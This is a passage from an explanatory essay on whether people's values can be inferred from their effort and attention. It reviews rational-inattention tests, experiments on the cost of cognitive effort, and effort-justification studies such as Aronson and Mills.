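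| | Right ⅔ of the time | Right ¾ of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Problem paying 10 or 20 | 10 | 11¼ |
| Problem paying 10 or 10 | 6⅔ | 7½ |

She received 10 in one problem and 7½ in the other, a total of 17½. If she had swapped her attention between them, she would have received 11¼ and 6⅔, a total of 17 11/12. The swap would have earned her more for the same total effort, because it uses the same two levels of attention.

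The burden of attention can't explain her choices. In the problem paying 10 or 20, raising her accuracy from ⅔ to ¾ would have gained her 1¼. She didn't do it, so the burden of the extra attention must have been at least 1¼. In the problem paying 10 or 10, the same increase gained her only ⅚, and she did make it, so the burden must have been at most ⅚, which contradicts the first bound. If her real knowledge was better than these averages, the conflict is at least as great, because better knowledge would have been worth at least as much in the other problem.

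The general condition covers cycles of any length. Write G(A, π) for the expected payoff in problem A of someone who pays attention in way π and then acts as well as she can on what she learns. If she used π₁ in problem A₁, π₂ in problem A₂, and so on, then

G(A₁, π₁) + G(A₂, π₂) + … + G(Aₙ, πₙ) ≥ G(A₁, π₂) + G(A₂, π₃) + … + G(Aₙ, π₁).

Caplin and Dean prove that a record fits some cost of attention exactly when it satisfies both conditions. The conditions are necessary because a person who breaks either one could have done better whatever attention cost her. To show that they are also sufficient, Caplin and Dean construct a cost function for every record that passes. They use a result that Tjalling Koopmans and Martin Beckmann published in 1957 about assigning economic activities, such as factories, to sites. If no reshuffling of the factories would raise their total profit, there are rents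 at which each factory does best on the site it already has. Caplin and Dean replace the factories with decision problems and the sites with ways of paying attention, and the rents become the costs of attention.

### The shopper's test in reverse

This reasoning resembles the test of the shopper's purchases. For her, the observer looked for values that satisfied a list of inequalities, and the generalised axiom said when he would find them. Here he looks for costs, K, such that for every pair of problems

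Kᵢ − Kⱼ ≥ G(Aⱼ, πᵢ) − G(Aⱼ, πⱼ).

If she could have used πᵢ in problem j and didn't, its extra cost must have been at least as large as its extra benefit. The engineers Kunal Pattanayak and Vikram Krishnamurthy have worked out how this kind of test relates to the generalised axiom.

The observer sees a different side of the comparison in each setting. In the shop, he knew what each basket cost and inferred what it was worth to her. In the experiment, he knows what each correct answer is worth, because he is paying for it, and infers how burdensome attention is. He could not infer both sides from either record alone.

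As with the shopper, many different cost functions may fit the same record. Caplin and Dean prove that if some cost function fits a record, so does one that assigns zero cost to paying no attention and never assigns a lower cost to learning more. These assumptions are natural, but this kind of data therefore can't test them.

He can sometimes refute a slightly stronger assumption, that learning more always costs something. Caplin and Dean give an example in their online appendix. A person can bet on either of two equally likely states and win 10 if she is right, or take a safe option that pays 7.5. She never takes the safe option, and her bets are right ¾ of the time, so she earns 7.5 on average. She could have earned the same by taking the safe option without learning anything, so if the theory is right, learning cost her nothing.

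### What people did

In their simplest experiment, Caplin and Dean varied the prize for a correct bet among $2, $10, $20 and $30. Each of the 46 students answered 200 questions, 50 at each prize, and the experimenters paid out on one question picked at random. The share of correct bets rose from 62% at $2 to 77% at $30. Only one student significantly violated no improving action switches, and 83% did not significantly violate no improving attention cycles.

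Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay had derived a stranger prediction from the theory, that adding an option can make people choose an existing one more often. Caplin and Dean tested this in another experiment, with 44 students. The students could choose a safe option that paid 23, or an option that paid 21 if there were 49 red balls and 25 if there were 51. They had little to gain from knowing the number, and mostly took the safe option. Even when there were 51 red balls, they chose the 21-or-25 option only 23% of the time. Caplin and Dean then added a third option, which in its most extreme version paid 40 if there were 49 red balls and nothing if there were 51. With that option available, the students chose the 21-or-25 option 39% of the time when there were 51 red balls.

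Tastes alone can't easily explain this. If a person's liking for each option merely fluctuates, a new option can take choices away from the old ones but can't make any of them more popular. Rational inattention explains it easily. The 40-or-nothing option made looking at the balls worthwhile, and students who looked and found 51 did best by taking the option that paid 25. An observer without the answer key might have concluded that the students had started to like the 21-or-25 option more.

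Caplin and Dean also tested whether people pay more attention where the prize is larger. The screen now had 29, 31, 69 or 71 red balls. Students could tell the low pair (29 and 31) from the high pair (69 and 71) at a glance, but would struggle to tell the two numbers within a pair apart. When every correct answer paid 1, the 24 students were right about the low pair 67% of the time. When the prize for the low pair rose to 10 and the prize for the high pair stayed at 1, they were right about the low pair 77% of the time. Raising the high pair's prize in the same way increased accuracy on that pair only from 63% to 68%, which could easily have been chance.

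Dean and Neligh (2017) repeated and extended this work with other subjects in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*. Adding an attractive third option again made an existing one more popular, raising its share from 28% to 56% in the state where it paid best. When they varied the prize for a correct answer, 81% of their 52 subjects showed no significant violation of either condition.

### How much does passing prove?

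Some of these tests are easy to pass. When the prize is the same in both states, the no improving attention cycles condition requires only that accuracy never fall as the prize rises, which Dean and Neligh describe as undemanding. A subject who ignored the screen and tossed a coin would satisfy both conditions, because she would be right half the time at every prize. According to the theory, paying attention takes more effort than the prizes are worth to her. A subject who counted every ball for even the smallest prize would also pass, since attention could take her almost no effort. Dean and Neligh found people close to both extremes.

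So the pass rates are weaker evidence for the theory than they look. The rise in average accuracy from 62% to 77% adds some evidence, because it shows that attention responded to the prize, but only 54% of Caplin and Dean's subjects made significantly different choices at different prizes. The old option's rise in popularity is stronger evidence, because the theory predicted it and simpler theories rule it out.

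The rise in accuracy also counts against the idea that people attend as well as their limited capacity allows. Someone with a fixed capacity can choose what to look at, but she gains nothing by holding back. In each problem, the way she paid attention should therefore have served her at least as well as any way she paid attention in the others. Newer tests of fixed capacity rely on this requirement, which is stricter than no improving attention cycles because that condition compares only totals across several problems. At the $2 prize, the students earned an average of $1.24 a question. With the accuracy they achieved at $30, they would have earned $1.54, so they were not at their limit. This is the same kind of evidence sought in the gun-to-the-head test, obtained here by raising the prize to $30.

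A theory that allows any cost of attention is hard to refute. Economists who apply rational inattention usually assume something more definite, that the cost is proportional to how much the person expects to reduce her uncertainty, as measured by a quantity called Shannon entropy. For two equally likely states and a prize r for being right in either, this implies that her accuracy p satisfies

ln(p / (1 − p)) = r / κ,

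where κ is the cost of a unit of information. One observation is enough to fix κ, and the formula then predicts her accuracy for every other prize.

Dean and Neligh's subjects did not behave as the formula predicts. Each correct answer raised their chance of winning $40, and when it added 5 percentage points, their average accuracy was 67%. That implies a κ of about 7, so when a correct answer added 95 points, they should have made fewer than one mistake in 500,000 questions. They were actually right 75% of the time. Averages can mislead when people differ this much, but the same pattern appeared within individuals. In 221 comparisons of the same person's accuracy at two prizes, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than predicted in 66 and significantly faster in 8. The formula also implies that telling 50 red balls from 51 should be as easy as telling 41 from 60, and that prediction also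 did poorly.

These failures don't refute the general theory, because it also allows a cost that rises more steeply. Changing the cost in this way is reasonable, since nobody had a strong reason to expect the simple formula to hold. But the experiments therefore give much stronger support to the claim that people trade attention against reward than to any particular account of what attention costs.

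### How closely the cost can be estimated

The choices do place limits on the cost. Suppose one student was right 62% of the time when the prize was $2 and 77% of the time when it was $30, and that she values money in proportion to its amount. At $2, the extra accuracy would have gained her an average of 15% of $2, or 30 cents, per question, and she didn't make the extra effort. At $30, she made the effort and gained an average of $4.50. The extra attention therefore cost her between 30 cents and $4.50 a question.

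This range is wide, but the observer can narrow it by watching what she does at prizes in between. If she is already right 77% of the time for a $10 prize, the upper limit falls to $1.50. But he learns only the difference in cost between two ways of paying attention. To find the total cost of either, he has to assume that paying no attention costs nothing.

He can run the test without knowing how she looked at the screen. Caplin and Dean prove that the same two conditions apply whether she decides at the start how much to learn or gathers information bit by bit and stops when she has enough. This helps in testing the theory in general, but it also means her bets can't show which of the two she did.

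### What if the values are unknown?

All these calculations require the observer to know what each outcome is worth to the person and how likely she thinks each state is before she looks. Experimenters supply both by setting the prizes and announcing the odds. Dean and Neligh paid in chances of winning a fixed prize because $40 may not be worth twice as much to someone as $20, but a 40% chance of winning is worth exactly twice a 20% chance if people maximise expected utility.

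Caplin and Dean also consider an observer who knows neither the values nor the odds. The observer can still ask whether any combination of values, odds and costs fits the record, excluding the case where the person is indifferent to everything. Even this weak theory can fail, because some records fit no such combination. For example, suppose two drinks machines, one with coffee and the other with tea, swap places unpredictably, while a third always dispenses coffee. When all three are working, a woman checks the first two and uses whichever has coffee. When the third is out of order, she always uses the machine on the left, whatever is in it.

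If she prefers tea, she has no reason to seek out coffee when all three machines are working. If she prefers coffee, she could have had it from the third machine without checking the others, so checking must take her no effort. But then she should have checked when the third machine was out of order, because that was the only way to be sure of getting coffee. No combination of values, odds and mental effort explains both choices.

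So an observer can sometimes refute the theory without knowing what a person values, but he can't use it to find out how much she values anything. If he doubles all her values and costs, every inequality still holds, so the new numbers fit equally well. Nina and Ruth made the same effort at the puzzle because one had twice the value and twice the cost of the other, and they would produce the same record here too.

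The odds matter because a person who looks only briefly relies on what she already believed. If a student distrusted the announcement and thought most screens had 51 red balls, she might sensibly bet on 51 unless she saw clear evidence for 49. An observer who assumed she believed the announcement could misjudge whether she was using her information well.

The theory also allows the cost of attention to depend in any way on what the person believed beforehand. As Dean and Neligh point out, the "no improving attention cycles" condition therefore does not restrict how behaviour changes when only the odds change. The "no improving action switches" condition still applies. In their experiment varying the odds, none of the 54 subjects significantly violated it when the odds were even, but 11% did when one state had an 85% chance. Some people seem to have acted on a hunch from the screen when they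 would have done better to rely on the odds.

Outside the laboratory, an observer has to estimate how likely each state is. Caplin suggests using how often each state occurred. In a study of whether shoppers notice that a displayed price leaves out sales tax, for example, the observer would use the share of displayed prices that included tax. This works if shoppers know roughly how common such prices are. A shopper who wrongly believes that every displayed price includes tax may not check for it because of that mistake, just as Tony never tried Pizza Vesuvio because he thought it was closed.

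### Deciding to stop thinking

The student's exam requires her to reason as well as notice things. When she works on a statistics problem, all the information may already be on the page, but she still has to decide whether to think for another ten minutes. In *Cost-benefit analysis in reasoning* (2018; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2022), Alaoui and Penta ask under what conditions an observer may describe such a decision as weighing a cost against a benefit.

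They treat thinking as a series of steps. After each one, the person can act on what she has understood so far or take another step. The observer may also offer her a bonus for taking it. Alaoui and Penta (2021) set out the properties that her attitudes must have in a companion note, which extends the theory to people who look more than one step ahead. Three of these properties do most to separate cost from benefit:

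- **Scope.** If her payoff will be the same whatever she chooses, she doesn't want to think further. It also makes no difference to her thinking if the observer adds the same amount to the payoff of every action.
- **Cost-independence.** When her choice makes no difference to her payoff, the bonus that is just enough to get her to take another step is the same whether that payoff is large or small.
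- **Continuity.** If some bonus would get her to take another step, there is a bonus that leaves her exactly indifferent.

Together they give the observer a way to measure the cost. Suppose the student faces a quiz on which every answer gets full marks. She has no reason to think about it, so if she needs £3 to spend ten more minutes on it, then ten minutes of thinking costs her £3. If she later spends ten more minutes on a real quiz without a bonus, the observer can infer that she expected them to be worth at least £3 to her. He can do this because he measured the cost separately from the benefit, which the student's observers had no way to do.

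The method would be hard to carry out. The observer would have to make sure that she thought about the quiz for ten minutes, since she could just stare at it and still collect the £3. He would also have to assume that thinking about a pointless quiz is as hard for her as thinking about a real one. The pointless quiz might be harder because it is boring, or easier because nothing depends on it.

The observer also needs to know how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose she needs two steps to solve a problem, and each takes 2 units of effort. The first step achieves nothing by itself, but the second leads to a solution worth 6 units of effort to her. If she looks only one step ahead, she will compare a benefit of 0 with an effort of 2 and give up. If she looks two steps ahead, she will compare a benefit of 6 with an effort of 4 and carry on. An observer who saw her give up, and assumed she was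 looking two steps ahead, would wrongly conclude that the solution was worth less than 4 to her.

Alaoui and Penta describe their properties as weak and intuitive, and think the cost-benefit description suits a large class of problems. But they name patterns it doesn't seem to fit, including choking under pressure and aversion to thinking or overthinking.

Choking is a particular danger for anyone who infers values from effort. If the student's scholarship depends on the exam, she may be too frightened to think clearly, so the stakes make each step harder. The observer can then learn little about how hard it is for her to think about the exam from the £3 she wanted for thinking about the pointless quiz. If he assumes that both are equally hard, he will take the drop in her thinking as the stakes rise to mean that she cares less about the exam, when the cause is her fear of failing something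 that now matters more to her.

Some people would pay to avoid making a decision, perhaps because they know they won't be able to stop thinking about it once they start. This aversion to thinking is awkward for a cost-benefit account, which implies that the chance to think can't hurt a person because she can always decline it and act at once. A person who is averse in this way doesn't choose how much to think as the account requires.

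Thinking can also have effects that people care about for their own sake. Caplin discusses people who refuse to learn whether they face a threatening illness such as Huntington's disease, because their beliefs affect how frightened they are. The student who avoids past papers because she dreads finding out how little she knows is a milder case. An observer could include her dread in the cost of thinking, but that cost would then depend on what she expected to learn and how much the exam mattered to her, so he could no longer measure it on a quiz where nothing was at stake.

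### Does this break the circle?

Attention can largely be tested as a choice. The observer infers what a person noticed by comparing her choices with facts that don't depend on her, such as the number of red balls. He then infers how much effort attention took in some problems and uses that to rule out certain choices in others. If she makes one of those choices anyway, that counts against the theory. A defender of the exclusivity claim, who admits only choices as evidence, could accept nearly all of this, since the facts used for comparison are not reports of anybody's thoughts. He would have more trouble with the odds, because he has to assume that she believes them.

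The circularity about value remains, but it is now in the test's assumptions. The observer takes a correct answer to be worth the prize he set, but the student may care about more than the prize. Suppose the student who was right 62% of the time for $2 and 77% of the time for $30 also values being right at $10 per question. Her accuracy still rises with the prize, so she still passes the test. But correct answers were worth $12 and $40 to her, so the extra attention must have cost her between $1.80 and $6, not between 30 cents and $4.50. She would also pass if being right were worth an extra $100 to her, and the observer would have to raise his estimate of the cost again.

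The student's observers face the same difficulty, with much less evidence than the experimenters had. Caplin and Dean watched each person face the same problem 50 times and assumed that concentrating was equally hard each time, while the student will take her exam once. The observers could give her quizzes with different prizes, and might learn how much more attentive she is when the prize is £10 rather than £1. To learn what the exam itself is worth to her, they would still need to measure how hard she finds the effort without first assuming how much she values the exam.

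## How do experiments separate value from the cost of thinking?

Psychologists have tried to measure how hard people find thinking by setting the pay for an easier and a harder mental task and letting people choose between them. If the pay is the same, money can't explain why someone picks the easier task. If the harder task pays more, the smallest bonus for which someone will take it indicates how much they mind the extra difficulty.

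### Equal pay, unequal difficulty

The equal-pay design is known as demand selection. In *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) ran six experiments to test whether people avoid mental work as they avoid physical work. *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* describes an exact replication of one of them. A participant picks one of two balls on a screen and then sees a digit. If the digit is blue, she says whether it is higher or lower than 5, and if it is yellow, whether it is odd or even. The question changes 90% of the time with one ball and 10% with the other. She has to try both but may stay with one if she comes to prefer it.

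Both balls lead to the same two questions and the same mouse buttons. They differ in how often she has to switch between the two rules, which requires cognitive control. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, 811 people made choices of this kind and picked the easier option 65% of the time on average. In *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, which used a different pair of tasks, 50 people picked the easier one 87% of the time.

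We can't tell from these choices how much people mind the harder option. Someone who always picks the easier ball may mind switching only slightly, because she gives up nothing by avoiding it. She may also be avoiding mistakes rather than effort, since accuracy in the larger study was 95% with the easier option and 93% with the harder one. Inability seems a poor explanation, though, because people with higher IQs in that study avoided the harder option somewhat more, although they presumably found it less difficult. Perhaps they noticed sooner which option was easier.

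### Pricing the harder task

Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, also varied the pay, in a design known as effort discounting. Participants watched letters appear one at a time and said whether each one matched the letter a fixed number of places back. In the 1-back task they compared each letter with the previous one, while the 4-back task required them to hold four letters in mind and keep replacing them. After practising every level, each participant chose between repeating the 1-back for a smaller sum and repeating a harder level for $2.

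The offer for the 1-back began at $1. It went down if she took it and up if she refused it, and each change was half the size of the one before. Someone who would be indifferent at $0.98 would make these choices:

| Choice | Pay for 1-back | Pay for 4-back | She picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $2.00 | 1-back |
| 2 | $0.50 | $2.00 | 4-back |
| 3 | $0.75 | $2.00 | 4-back |
| 4 | $0.88 | $2.00 | 4-back |
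| 5 | $0.94 | $2.00 | 4-back |
| 6 | $0.97 | $2.00 | 4-back |

After the sixth choice the offer rises once more, to $0.98, and the experimenters take this as her point of indifference. She needs an extra $1.02 to do the 4-back instead of the 1-back, which was the average for the 25 younger adults, aged 18 to 30. The 25 older adults, aged 63 to 88, were indifferent at $0.40 on average, so they needed an extra $1.60. The choices had consequences, because the experimenters picked one at random and had the participant do that task four more times for the pay she had accepted.

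The pay depended on keeping up the effort, not on accuracy, so someone who expected to do badly at the 4-back would lose no money by choosing it. The chance of success, which complicates the equation for the expected value of control, should therefore not affect the choice. Anything that both tasks offer equally, such as the satisfaction of helping with research, doesn't affect it either.

The comparison does not cancel out benefits that only the harder task offers. Suppose one woman would need $1.32 to make up for the strain of the 4-back, but gets 30 cents' worth of satisfaction from the challenge. She will ask for $1.02, the same as a woman who gets no satisfaction and needs $1.02 to make up for the strain. The experimenters also never offered less money for a harder task than for the easy one, so, as Westbrook and colleagues acknowledge, they could not have detected anyone who found the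 1-back so boring that she would have given up money to do the 2-back.

### Errors, time and muscle

People might avoid a harder task because it takes longer, leads to more mistakes, or involves more movement. Westbrook and colleagues fixed the pace, so every level took the same time. Mistakes did increase with difficulty, but difficulty still predicted people's choices after the experimenters controlled for each person's accuracy and speed. They also compared older adults on the 3-back with younger adults on the 4-back. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the older adults still needed a larger increase in pay to choose the harder task.

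*The role of cognitive effort in subjective reward devaluation and risky decision-making* (Apps, Grima and colleagues, 2015) tested the alternatives more directly. Its 40 participants watched for a 7 in a rapid stream of characters on one side of a screen, and had to shift their attention to the other side whenever a 3 appeared in the middle. Each trial lasted 14 seconds, whether it required one shift or six. Participants then chose between one shift for one credit and more shifts for more credits. The number of shifts predicted their choices better than their mistakes or button presses during training did. But mistakes and button presses also predicted choices, so effort wasn't the whole explanation.

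*Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying subjective valuation of effort costs* (Chong, Apps and colleagues, 2017) compared the same attention task with squeezing a handle. Both tasks offered the same credits and took 14 seconds. Participants succeeded on more than 80% of training trials, and their success rates did not predict their later choices. How much a person minded mental effort was not significantly related to how much she minded physical effort, although a study with only 34 participants could easily have missed a modest relationship. An observer who knows that the student runs every morning should therefore be cautious about concluding that she could make herself study.

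### A cost that changes with the pay

In a second experiment, Westbrook and colleagues offered 33 new participants either $1 or $5 for the harder levels. On average, people treated $1 for the 3-back as equivalent to $0.60 for the 1-back, and $5 as equivalent to $3.07. They would therefore give up $0.40 to avoid the extra difficulty of the 3-back when $1 was on offer, and $1.93 when $5 was. This is awkward for a theory that subtracts a fixed amount for effort from the reward, because it implies that the two figures should be equal if every dollar counts the same.

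One explanation is that each dollar matters less when there are more of them. Both figures are reductions of about 40%, so a fixed cost would fit if people cared about proportional changes in pay. Another is that the task is more of a strain when more money depends on it. People may also not subtract a cost at all. For mental effort, the formula that best fitted the choices in the experiment by Chong and colleagues was

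value = R / (1 + kE),

where R is the reward, E is the level of effort and k measures how much the person minds it. If k and E are both 1, an offer of 4 credits is worth 2 and an offer of 10 is worth 5. The same effort takes away 2 credits in one case and 5 in the other. For physical effort the best formula was R − kE², which takes away the same amount whatever the reward.

This makes it risky to measure the cost of thinking at one level of reward and use that measurement at another, which is another reason not to apply the student's £3 figure from the pointless quiz to her exam.

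### Is a price an explanation?

Westbrook and colleagues believe that their method, which prices effort in dollars, offers "an escape from a traditionally circular logic about effort". Researchers had treated poor performance or a strong bodily response as a sign of effort because it occurred on a demanding task. A dollar price avoids that circle. But saying that a participant avoided the 4-back because it costs her $1.02 only restates her choices, unless the $1.02 also predicts something else.

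People who needed less extra pay to do a harder task scored higher on the Need for Cognition scale, a questionnaire about how much they enjoy demanding thought, although the pay they needed accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their scores. A defender of the exclusivity claim couldn't use the questionnaire but could use a second set of choices. Bustamante, Baker and colleagues, in *Novel methods for measuring the cost of cognitive control*, measured this cost in two ways. In one task, people collected diminishing rewards from a patch and had to do an N-back memory task to reach a fresh one. The experimenters calculated how much reward each person gave up by staying too long. In the other task, they estimated how many easy word-reading trials a person would do to avoid one trial of naming the ink colour.

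The two costs were correlated. Musslick's earlier simulations suggested that such a correlation might reflect only a general indifference to money, but people in the second task traded one kind of work for another. This is the right kind of test, because a cost inferred from one set of choices helps predict a different set. However, the evidence is weak because there were only 18 participants.

The price is also less informative when comparing people, as with Nina and Ruth. Older adults might need more extra pay because they find thinking harder or because they care less about a dollar. Westbrook and colleagues found that income did not explain the difference between the age groups and that older adults did respond to larger sums, but they accept that they can't rule out the second explanation. The age difference itself is also uncertain. *Aging and Economic Preferences*, a meta-analysis,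 found no significant effect of age on attitudes to effort overall. It found signs of an effect specific to mental effort, but from a small number of studies.

### Unable, unwilling or unconvinced

Outside these experiments, an observer usually sees how well someone did and has to guess why. Musslick, Cohen and Shenhav (2019), in *Decomposing Individual Differences in Cognitive Control*, simulated 100 people who chose their effort according to the theory. They differed in how practised they were, how much a given amount of control improved their performance, how costly they found control, and how much they valued rewards. All four affected how many mistakes they made on the Stroop task.

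Musslick and colleagues also simulated effort discounting, and practice, ability and cost all affected the results. A person who asks for more money to do a harder task may dislike effort more or may need more effort to do the task. Comparing equally accurate people doesn't separate these explanations. If the older adults worked harder to reach the same accuracy as the younger ones, they may have needed more pay even though each unit of effort was no more unpleasant for them.

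*Leveraging Psychometrics of Rational Inattention to Estimate Individual Differences* (Ham, Grahek and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring accuracy at many levels of reward. If an improvement appears only when the reward reaches 5, the effort behind it presumably cost about as much as the improvement was worth at that reward. Adding up these costs gives the total cost of the extra effort. Suppose someone's accuracy rises steadily from 60% with no reward to 80% with a reward of 10. She improved by 20 percentage points at an average reward of 5, so the extra effort cost her 0.2 × 5 = 1.

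In a simulation of 1,000 people, this measure tracked their ability and their cost of control better than the usual Stroop score did. But the simulated people all placed the same value on being right, apart from any reward, and their sensitivity to rewards varied by only about 5% either way. The simulation therefore tested the method only on people whose values hardly differed, whereas the student's observers are trying to find out whether her values differ from her classmates'.

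The measure also gives a cost of zero to anyone whose accuracy doesn't change with the reward. Someone who is right 60% of the time at every reward may be unable to do better, may not want the money, or may think that trying harder won't help.

The last possibility matters in depression. Stolicyn, Romaniuk and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Link Between Motivational Factors and Cognitive Deficits in Depression*, modelled a memory test in which a person sees a pattern and, a few seconds later, picks it out from similar ones. Simulated healthy people were right about 90% of the time. Cutting the value of a correct answer by 79% lowered their accuracy to 79.2%. With the value restored, a 40% cut in their belief that their effort affected the result lowered accuracy to 79.1%.

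Stolicyn and colleagues chose the two cuts to produce similar falls in performance, but the match still shows that a person who doesn't care and a person who thinks caring is pointless can perform equally badly. The model predicts that a brain signal that follows feedback would be weaker in the first person than in the second. The researchers collected no new data to test this prediction. They also left the cost of effort unchanged, although they cite evidence that depression probably changes it too.

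Normal accuracy can also hide changes in motivation. The researchers modelled a test in which a person reports the direction of an arrow and ignores the arrows around it. In the model, caring less about success reduced accuracy, and minding mistakes more increased it. When they combined the two changes, accuracy was normal, and the only signs of a difference were slower correct answers and a stronger brain response to errors.

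An experimenter might pay for effort instead of results, as Westbrook and colleagues did, to tell whether a person cares little about rewards or doubts that effort will earn them. Someone who expects to fail whatever she does still has a reason to take money for trying, unlike someone who cares little about rewards. If the student refused to study for the exam but gladly accepted £5 an hour to work through the same problems, hopelessness would be a more plausible explanation than laziness.

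### When people want the harder option

These designs mostly assume that people need compensation for effort. But *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* reports that some people sometimes freely chose a harder task, especially when they could expect a larger reward. The paper suggests that the harder task barely affected these people's performance, or that they didn't mind the effort.

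Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman (2025), in *Effort Can Have Positive, Negative, and Nonmonotonic Impacts on Outcome Value*, found that effort sometimes made an outcome more attractive. Their participants chose between money and an item that came with some amount of stair climbing. For people who had experienced the climbing and could see the item, more climbing lowered the item's value if the climb was still to come and raised it if the climb was over. Within the same situation, some people valued the item more as the effort increased, some valued it less, and for others the effect changed direction.

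To describe all these patterns, Marcowski and colleagues use a formula with a benefit of effort and a cost of effort:

value = x × [1 + ωδ₁E^γ₁ − (1 − ω)δ₂E^γ₂].

Here x is the item's value without effort, E is the effort, and ω is the weight on the benefit. The δs set how large the benefit and cost are, and the γs set how they grow with effort. For example, if x = 10, ω = ½, δ₁ = 1, δ₂ = 2, γ₁ = ½ and γ₂ = 2, then a quarter of the maximum effort raises the value from 10 to about 11.9, while the maximum effort lowers it to 5.

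This formula fitted people's choices better than earlier ones, but it has five adjustable numbers and can produce a curve that rises, falls, or does both in turn. An observer who used it to explain the student's three hours could assume that she enjoyed the first hour and hated the fourth. He would need many more observations to show that this assumption was wrong.

### Why should thinking cost anything?

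If scientists understood why thinking is costly, they might be able to estimate its cost from the task and the person's brain, without looking at her choices. An observer could then use her choices to infer her values. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026), in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, point out that economic accounts of effort don't explain the cost, but assume it and describe how people respond to it. The cost is real, since people will accept physical pain to avoid the hardest levels of the N-back.

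One theory Otto and colleagues review is that control is costly because many tasks share representations in the brain. Sharing helps people learn but can make tasks interfere with each other, so tasks with more potential for interference should be more costly. People do avoid switching between tasks that share stimuli and responses. An experiment on the wages people wanted for different versions of the N-back also found that resisting distractors was one of the more costly parts.

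A related explanation is that the cost of thinking about one thing is the value of whatever else the person could be doing with her mind. Otto and colleagues find this too loosely specified. If the alternative to the N-back is daydreaming, and daydreaming is equally pleasant whichever level she is doing, then the 3-back should cost no more than the 2-back. To explain why it costs more, a defender has to suppose that the 2-back leaves more room for daydreaming than the 3-back does.

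There is some evidence that alternatives affect how much effort people choose to make. Otto and Daw (2019), in *The opportunity cost of time modulates cognitive effort*, had people judge which of two squares contained more dots, as many times as they could in 20 minutes. The reward for a correct answer drifted up and down. The 32 people in the analysis answered faster and made more mistakes when recent rewards had been high, which made each second worth more. Otto and Daw interpret this as a withdrawal of effort. An observer who looked only at the mistakes might have concluded that people cared less about the task when rewards were highest.

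If the cost of thinking is the value of what the agent could have done instead, appealing to that cost is a poor answer to the charge of circularity. The student's cost of studying would depend on how much she values a free evening, so the observer would have to know some of her values to infer the others. He might learn how much she values free evenings from her other choices, such as which jobs she turns down, but he would still be inferring a value from a choice.

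Other theories depend less on values. In some, such as Piray and Daw's, the cost of thinking grows with how far a person has to move from her prior beliefs or inclinations. In principle, a researcher could calculate this for a task before anyone chose whether to do it. So far, though, these theories mainly try to explain why some tasks take more effort than others, while the student's observers want to know whether statistics takes more effort for her than for her classmates.

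### Inferring value from someone else's effort

People begin inferring values from effort in infancy. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, showed infants an animated character that would jump a medium wall but not a high one to reach one goal, and a low wall but not a medium one to reach another. The infants then saw the character choose between the two goals when both were easy to reach. They looked longer when it chose the goal it had made less effort to reach, which suggests they expected the other choice, since infants tend to look longer at unexpected events. The results were similar with gaps of different widths and slopes of different steepness, so the infants seem to have been responding to something more general than the height of a wall.

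The infants' inference was a good one because the same character pursued both goals, so differences in ability could not explain what it did. The infants could also see how high each wall was. The student's observers can likewise compare how much effort she puts into different courses. If she spends thirty hours on a history course that she finds as difficult as statistics, they have a reason to think she cares more about history. But unlike the infants, they can't see how difficult each task is for her.

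Observers can also time a decision. People take longer to choose when the options are close in value, so a long decision time doesn't necessarily mean they care a great deal about the result. Chong and colleagues note that researchers have used decision time as an index of difficulty. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, used this relationship to infer how strongly people preferred what they chose. Even when everyone picked the same option, they could use response times to rank people by the strength of their preference and to predict who would change their minds if they faced the same choice again.

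In a standard model of decisions, a choice can be slow because the options are close in value or because the person is cautious. Evidence builds up unsteadily until it reaches one of two boundaries, one for each option, and the person then chooses that option. On average the evidence drifts towards the better option, and it drifts faster when that option is much better. A more cautious person sets the boundaries further apart. Suppose the drift is 1 a second, the boundaries are 2 apart, and the random variation is 1 on the same scale. She then takes 0.76 seconds on average and picks the better option 88% of the time. If the options are closer in value and the drift is only 0.25, she takes 0.98 seconds on average and picks the better one 62% of the time. If the drift stays at 1 but high stakes lead her to set the boundaries 2.37 apart, she also takes 0.98 seconds on average, but she picks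 the better option 91% of the time.

An observer who times a single choice cannot tell whether a slow chooser is nearly indifferent or just cautious. He would have to see the same choice several times, because a nearly indifferent person often changes her mind and a cautious one rarely does. Suppose the student spends a whole day deciding whether to take a café shift on an evening when she could study. She may be slow only because the wages and the evening's study are worth about the same to her, which could be true whether she cares about both a great deal or hardly at all. Her friends therefore can't infer from the delay alone how much the exam means to her.

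## Does effort create the value it seems to reveal?

The methods described so far assume that an agent's values are in place before she acts. The student's observers ask how much the exam mattered to her when she decided how long to study. But people often say that they came to care about something by working at it. Suppose the student studied for thirty hours, and by the end the exam mattered a great deal to her. An observer might explain the thirty hours by how much she cared, but if the work made her care, he would have the explanation backwards.

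### A severe initiation

Members of clubs with painful initiations tend to think highly of their clubs. This could be because only the keenest applicants put up with the pain. In *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), Aronson and Mills tested whether the pain itself has an effect by choosing at random who would go through a severe initiation.

Aronson and Mills recruited 63 college women to join a discussion group on the psychology of sex. Twenty-one joined straight away. Another 21 first had to read out five words that were related to sex but not obscene. The remaining 21 had to read out twelve obscene words and two vivid descriptions of sex from novels. The experimenter presented the reading as a test of embarrassment and told every woman who took it that she had passed. Each woman then listened through headphones to what she thought was her new group talking.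 She actually heard a recording, made as dull as possible, of three students talking haltingly about the sexual behaviour of lower animals.

The women rated the discussion and the speakers on 17 scales from 0 to 15. The average total was 195.3 after the severe initiation, 171.1 after the mild one and 166.7 after none. The last figure seems to be wrong, since that group's separate scores for the discussion and the speakers add up to 170.1, but the severe group's ratings are much higher either way. The women were randomly assigned to an initiation and only one refused the test, so keenness can't explain the difference.

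This is the classic evidence for effort justification, the tendency to value something more for having worked or suffered for it. But the women experienced only a few minutes of embarrassment and hardly had to think, so it is hard to generalize from them to a student who spends evenings with a statistics book.

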